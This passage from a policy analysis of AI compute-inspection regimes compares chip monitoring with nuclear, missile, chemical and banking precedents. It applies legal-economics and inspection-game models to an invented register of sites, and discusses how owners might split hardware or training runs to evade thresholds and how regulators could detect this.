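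A transportable reactor could complicate the division between states. Suppose a company in a country with nuclear weapons built and fuelled a reactor, then shipped it to a country without them. The first country's voluntary agreement would not guarantee inspectors access to the factory, while the second country's agreement would cover the reactor and all its fuel. Inspectors might therefore not see the reactor until the fuel was sealed inside. The obvious solution is for inspectors to verify and seal the fuel at the factory, as engineers would do with the hardware in an inspected container, but both governments would have to cooperate.

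Submarines are harder still, because their owners keep their locations secret. The standard agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards for non-weapon military uses, such as propulsion, if it makes an arrangement with the agency. The European Union noted in June 2026 that the agency was still discussing these arrangements with states planning nuclear-powered vessels. Kondratenkov complained that Australia's planned submarines would further burden the system. Neither case has yet produced a tested set of rules for a mobile facility.

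### How far the comparison holds for chips

The missile treaties covered small numbers of weapons. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and heavy bombers, while Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier AI chips. The two sides sent each other roughly 2,100 notifications a year, or about 1.3 for every launcher and bomber allowed. At the same rate, that many chips would generate about 26 million notifications a year. Software could process them, but nobody could investigate more than a tiny fraction.

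Identifiers work better than notifications for large numbers of items, because inspectors can read a random sample. Factory monitoring may work better still, because the workload depends on the number of gates rather than the number of items passing through them, and AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. However, the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object many metres long, whereas someone could carry a chip out in a coat pocket. Inspectors at a chip factory would therefore have to reconcile its production records with its shipments as well as watching the gate.

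Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, which comes as powder, liquid and scrap and gives a slightly different measurement each time. But accounting proves less about chips, because a banned training run leaves the owner with the same number of them, whereas diverting 8 kg of plutonium leaves a state's store 8 kg short. Nuclear accounting and missile counts are therefore good precedents for a chip registry but poor ones for finding misuse at a declared cluster.

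The chemical treaty is the closest precedent for that second task, since a chemical plant also keeps its equipment after making something illegal. But the product can leave traces. Nuclear inspectors also look for traces, wiping surfaces for laboratories to test for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. In 1992 such samples contradicted North Korea's account of how often it had separated plutonium. Computation leaves no comparable residue. Once an operator has deleted the model and the records, an inspector who arrives a month later may find only ordinary chips. Inspectors could therefore safely visit a server room as rarely as they visit chemical plants only if protected logs or stored fingerprints of traffic replaced the residue.

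The common measure is also less stable for AI. The IAEA can keep its figure of 8 kg of plutonium from one edition of its glossary to the next because the physics of a bomb does not change much. A fixed threshold in H100-equivalents allows more capable AI every year as algorithms improve. Governments can take a long time to correct an exemption even when the underlying quantity stays the same. For example, 13 states still have the original small quantities protocol.

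## What each design costs and what it finds

Rules that vary by type of site, like those in the chemical weapons treaty, cost more to write, learn and apply than a single rule. They are worth the extra money only if they let inspectors deter or catch more violations with the same budget. Nobody has yet run an inspection regime for AI compute, so any comparison rests on theory, hypothetical numbers and experience from other fields.

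### When a detailed rule repays its cost

In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995), the legal economist Louis Kaplow studied when a more complex rule makes people better off. He treats a rule as more complex if it distinguishes between more kinds of behaviour. Legislators must write these distinctions, and both the people subject to the rule and its enforcers must work out which ones apply. In return, penalties can be heavier for the most harmful activities and lighter for the least harmful, so the rule deters more of the serious harm and discourages less of the harmless activity.

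These benefits depend on people learning the rule, and some won't. As Kaplow (1997) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules*, a person with little to gain from an activity may give it up, and one with a great deal to gain may go ahead and take the risk. Those in between have the most reason to find out what the rule says. His example is a complicated set of rules on routes for hazardous goods. Most drivers never carry such goods and can ignore the rules, while firms that carry them regularly will learn the details. Heavy spending on compliance may therefore mean that many people are learning something that changes what they do, so it doesn't prove that a rule is too detailed.

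With separate rules for small rooms and gigawatt campuses, the owner of a room with 20 chips would need to learn only the rules for small rooms. Under a single rule strict enough for a campus, a university might give up a cluster that could do little harm. In Kaplow's analysis, precise rules are most worthwhile when information is easy to get and activities differ widely in the harm they cause. Both conditions seem to hold for categories defined by the number of chips, because owners know how many they have and sites range from a few chips to about a million.

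Categories defined by purpose are harder to justify. Kaplow considers a case in which people know what they are doing but the state must spend a lot to find out. Enforcers then have to pay to classify each case, even if the distinction changes nobody's behaviour. A special category for medical or military computing could have this problem. If inspectors classified such sites almost at random, the effect would be much the same as having no distinction.

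A chip register also depends on owners to report on themselves. Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when owners can learn the facts much more cheaply than the government can. But more detailed rules lead some people to gather information only to decide how best to report. An owner with 1,010 chips might pay a consultant to argue that 20 of them should not count. Complexity can save money, though, if it stops people from inventing elaborate ways around a simple rule. MIRI added a memory limit to its speed limit to try to prevent such workarounds.

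### Where inspectors should go

Kaplow's model helps to decide how many categories to have, but not how to divide inspectors among them. Game theorists have worked on that problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of it. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules and wants to avoid detection. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications including disarmament, auditing and environmental monitoring.

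Ticket checks on public transport in Munich are the simplest case in *Applications of Inspection Games* by Avenhaus (2004). A passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. If the fare were €3 and the fine €60, inspectors would need to check one passenger in 20 to reach that point. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. But fines are a poor measure of success. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines, just as an AI inspectorate that deterred every violation would find none.

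For arms control, Avenhaus derives a condition for deterrence. Ignoring false alarms, a state will comply if:

detection probability > gain ÷ (gain + sanction)

The gain is what the state gets from an undetected violation, and the sanction is what it loses if inspectors catch it. To deter a violation, the detection probability must exceed 50 per cent if the two are equal and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the sanction. False alarms raise the requirement because they harm states that comply.

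Avenhaus reports that when sites differ, inspectors must put more effort into the classes of site where violators stand to gain more, and that violations tend to concentrate there too. This supports frequent visits to large clusters. However, what matters is the gain from the violator's whole scheme, so a group of small sites that can work together may deserve more attention than any one of them would alone.

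*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) considers how to divide a fixed amount of effort between two parties. The inspector should spread the effort if each extra day of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the day before, and concentrate it on one party, chosen at random, if each extra day adds more. Each extra day may add less at a server room, because inspectors can count its chips on the first morning, but more at a campus if inspectors learn little until they have installed their instruments.

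Avenhaus and Kilgour also found that fixing the distribution of inspection effort in advance can be very inefficient. This counts against a treaty that guarantees every site an equal chance of a visit, and against one that sets a monthly schedule. The inspecting body could instead recalculate the distribution as it learned more. Ward and Schneider (2016) offer a nuclear precedent in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*. They combined a game-theoretic model with a simulation of violations at a uranium enrichment plant to find the best use of a limited budget within and across facilities. An AI version would need an estimate of how often inspectors recognise a banned computation, and there is little evidence to base this on for small sites.

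Inspectors may also benefit from announcing their plans. In one of Avenhaus's models, the state sometimes cheats if the inspector chooses only whether to check, but complies if the inspector always checks and credibly announces a suitable false-alarm rate. An inspecting body could similarly publish each site's chance of a visit while keeping the dates secret.

### A worked example with 6,420 sites

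The following numbers are invented. A register lists 20 large sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, 400 medium sites with 1,000 each, and 6,000 small sites with 20 each. The inspecting body can make 600 two-day visits a year. Under one plan, every site has the same chance of a visit, and no site receives more than one. Under the other, inspectors visit each large site every month and divide the remaining visits between the medium and small sites.

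| Type of site | Visits a year, equal chances | Chance of a visit to each site | Visits a year, tailored rules | Chance of a visit to each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | About 2 | 9.3% | 240 | Certain, every month |
| Medium | About 37 | 9.3% | 200 | 50% |
| Small | About 561 | 9.3% | 160 | 2.7% |

Under the equal plan, 93 per cent of visits go to small sites, which hold about 5 per cent of the computing capacity. Inspectors would visit only two of the 20 large sites in an average year.

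Now suppose that 100 small sites jointly carry out a banned training run. An inspector who visits one of them sees a room of chips that all appear in the register, and recognises the violation only 5 per cent of the time. The chance that inspectors discover the scheme within a year is:

1 − (1 − pr)^k

Here p is the chance of a visit to each site, r is the chance that a visit reveals the violation, and k is the number of sites involved. The chance of detection is about 37 per cent when all sites are equally likely to be visited and 12.5 per cent under tailored rules. The equal plan is therefore about three times as likely to detect a scheme of this kind.

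The equal plan performs much worse if one large site breaks the rules alone. With the same 5 per cent chance of recognition, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of discovering the violation in a year, compared with 46 per cent for twelve monthly visits. By Avenhaus's condition, the equal plan would deter the large site only if the sanction were more than 200 times the gain, whereas under tailored rules a sanction slightly larger than the gain would be enough. For the 100 small sites, the sanction would need to be about 1.7 times the gain under the equal plan and seven times under tailored rules.

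The gains also differ. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, the 100 small sites would need about six days to perform 10^24 operations, while one large site would need less than three hours. If a violation's value depends on computing capacity, the tailored plan puts more effort where the danger is greater. To get the better result from each plan, an inspecting body would need about 1,000 visits, two-thirds more than the budget allows.

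The results for small sites depend heavily on r, the chance that an inspector recognises the violation:

| Chance of recognition per visit | Detection under equal chances | Detection under tailored rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 37% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 85% | 41% |
| 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 100% | Over 99.9% | 93% |

If better logs raised recognition from 5 to 20 per cent, the tailored plan would detect the scheme more often than the equal plan did without them. Inspectors would have to make 640 visits to small sites, instead of 160, to achieve the same improvement through visits alone. Money for a tailored regime might therefore be better spent on logs and training than on more travel.

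The formula assumes that each visit is an independent chance to recognise the violation. That may be too optimistic, because the 100 sites might all use the same disguise. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance of knowing how to see through it, and otherwise missed it everywhere, the chance of detection would be about 5 per cent under the equal plan and 4.7 per cent under tailored rules, so the equal plan's advantage would almost disappear. For the same reason, the chance of detection from repeated visits to a large site would fall from 46 to 5 per cent, though this would still be about ten times the equal plan's chance at that site.

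If the 100 small sites were undeclared, neither plan would find any of them, because inspectors choose sites from the register. Finding them would require informants or records of payments and chips.

Under rules that follow the chip, inspectors could check protected logs from every registered site without a visit. Even if the logs had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the violation at each site, they would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a scheme that involved 100 sites. But if they also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of compliant small sites, inspectors would have to investigate about 60 false alarms a year, which would take up a tenth of their visits. One flaw in the logging hardware could also defeat the check at every site at once.

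### Splitting hardware to reach a lighter category

Any threshold gives owners a reason to stay below it, and a regime with several categories has several thresholds. Under the equal plan in the example, an owner has no reason to split a site into smaller declared sites, because each new one adds another chance of a visit. The owner gains only by getting below the declaration trigger, where visits stop altogether. Tailored rules add two more thresholds that owners have a reason to stay below.

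At the assumed rates, splitting a large site into medium ones lowers the owner's chance of detection only if 24 or fewer medium sites are enough. Suppose a large site has 100,000 H100-equivalents. If medium sites could have just under 10,000 each, the owner would need 11, and the chance of detection would fall from 46 to about 24 per cent. If they could have no more than 1,000 each, the owner would need 100, and the chance would rise to 92 per cent. Drafters who want several categories could therefore discourage splitting by leaving a wide gap between the categories' size limits, or remove the incentive by adding up everything that one owner holds, as the sample rulebook does.

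Banks have long dealt with this problem, which they call "structuring". From the 1970s, US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers made several smaller deposits instead. The authorities required banks to add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money was legal. Banks also had to report suspicious patterns in smaller sums. The draft treaty likewise forbids states to split clusters, and inspectors could also look for patterns across small sites.

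Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, apply the banking model to companies that rent out chips. Providers would have to notice when one customer posed as several, which they probably do already to stop customers from evading their terms of service. Government investigators could also make spot checks on companies. Customers who spread their work across several providers would be harder to catch. Providers could share information, but US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim suggest that legislation might have to protect providers that do so.

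*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) similarly says that one provider could fairly easily detect a run spread across its own data centres, but that several providers would find it hard to combine their data. The paper proposes a system for exchanging information without revealing customers' secrets. It also warns that if training compute keeps growing, evasive runs would be spread over more and more providers, making the data even harder to combine. However, the customer would also need more accounts, each of which could attract suspicion.

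Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. They examined the forms structuring could take and derived a way to detect it from what cloud providers could realistically observe. In a workshop version of the paper, they report that the method efficiently detects the evasion strategies they analysed. Kryś and colleagues are less confident. They think that providers might notice structuring from how much data a group of chips exchanges and which internet addresses it contacts, but that evaders could probably disguise these patterns. They recommend combining identity checks, workload monitoring and mechanisms in the chips, and say work on all three should move faster.

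These proposals for cloud providers do not easily extend to 100 privately owned rooms. A cloud company sees its customers' use of chips, as a bank sees its customers' deposits, but a firm that runs its own hardware may have no outside company to report it. The inspecting body would have to compare these sites' logs itself. Splitting a training run is also harder than splitting a deposit, even with low-communication methods. Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how often anyone will try.

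Drafters could instead lower the size at which monitoring begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers this a possible response if a limit on memory proves insufficient, but notes that it would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The paper also suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, or that intelligence agencies could search directly for illicit training. Drafters could also limit the speed of connections between chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the usefulness of such restrictions is "increasingly questionable".

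### The burden on universities and small firms

A low uniform threshold gives owners fewer boundaries to exploit but covers many people who have no wish to exploit them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators can spare start-ups, small businesses and academic researchers by setting training compute thresholds at a suitable level, because the cost of training a model rises with the compute used. A threshold that spares them today may not do so later, since the same money buys more computation every year. Similarly, the banking threshold stayed at $10,000 for decades while inflation reduced its real value, so banks had to report increasingly ordinary transactions.

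Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the threshold falls, but they don't estimate by how much, and their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. The invented register gives a rough idea of the paperwork. If all 6,000 small sites updated their entries every 90 days, as in the draft treaty, they would file about 24,000 updates a year. At one hour each, these would take 3,000 eight-hour days, while the 600 visits would last 1,200 days in total. Annual updates would take 750 days. Less frequent reports could therefore save small owners more time than less frequent visits.

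A visit is also a greater burden for a small organisation. A two-day inspection is routine for a campus with staff to handle it, but in a university laboratory the person who maintains the chips may also use them for research. In the example, a small site could expect a visit about once in 11 years if all sites had equal chances of inspection, and once in 37 or 38 years under tailored rules. Neither frequency seems oppressive. Continuous monitoring of the same site would be much more burdensome, so the objection to a uniform standard depends more on which checks it requires than on whether it requires registration.

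More thorough checks would also reveal more confidential information. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that providers can measure how much computation a customer uses without seeing confidential details of the model, while tests of the model's abilities may require access to those details. To re-run a sample of declared work, inspectors need the data that went into it.

Requiring every participant to give inspectors copies of its training data could be a serious problem for small sites that hold personal information. Kryś and colleagues see a possible benefit of decentralised training: it could use data that owners would never send to an AI company, such as private conversations, car telemetry or security-camera footage. The data could stay with its owner and inside its own country while still contributing to a shared model. That benefit would be lost if inspectors had to receive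 copies. Chip counts and logs of total computation would protect the data better, but they would give inspectors less chance of recognising a banned run.
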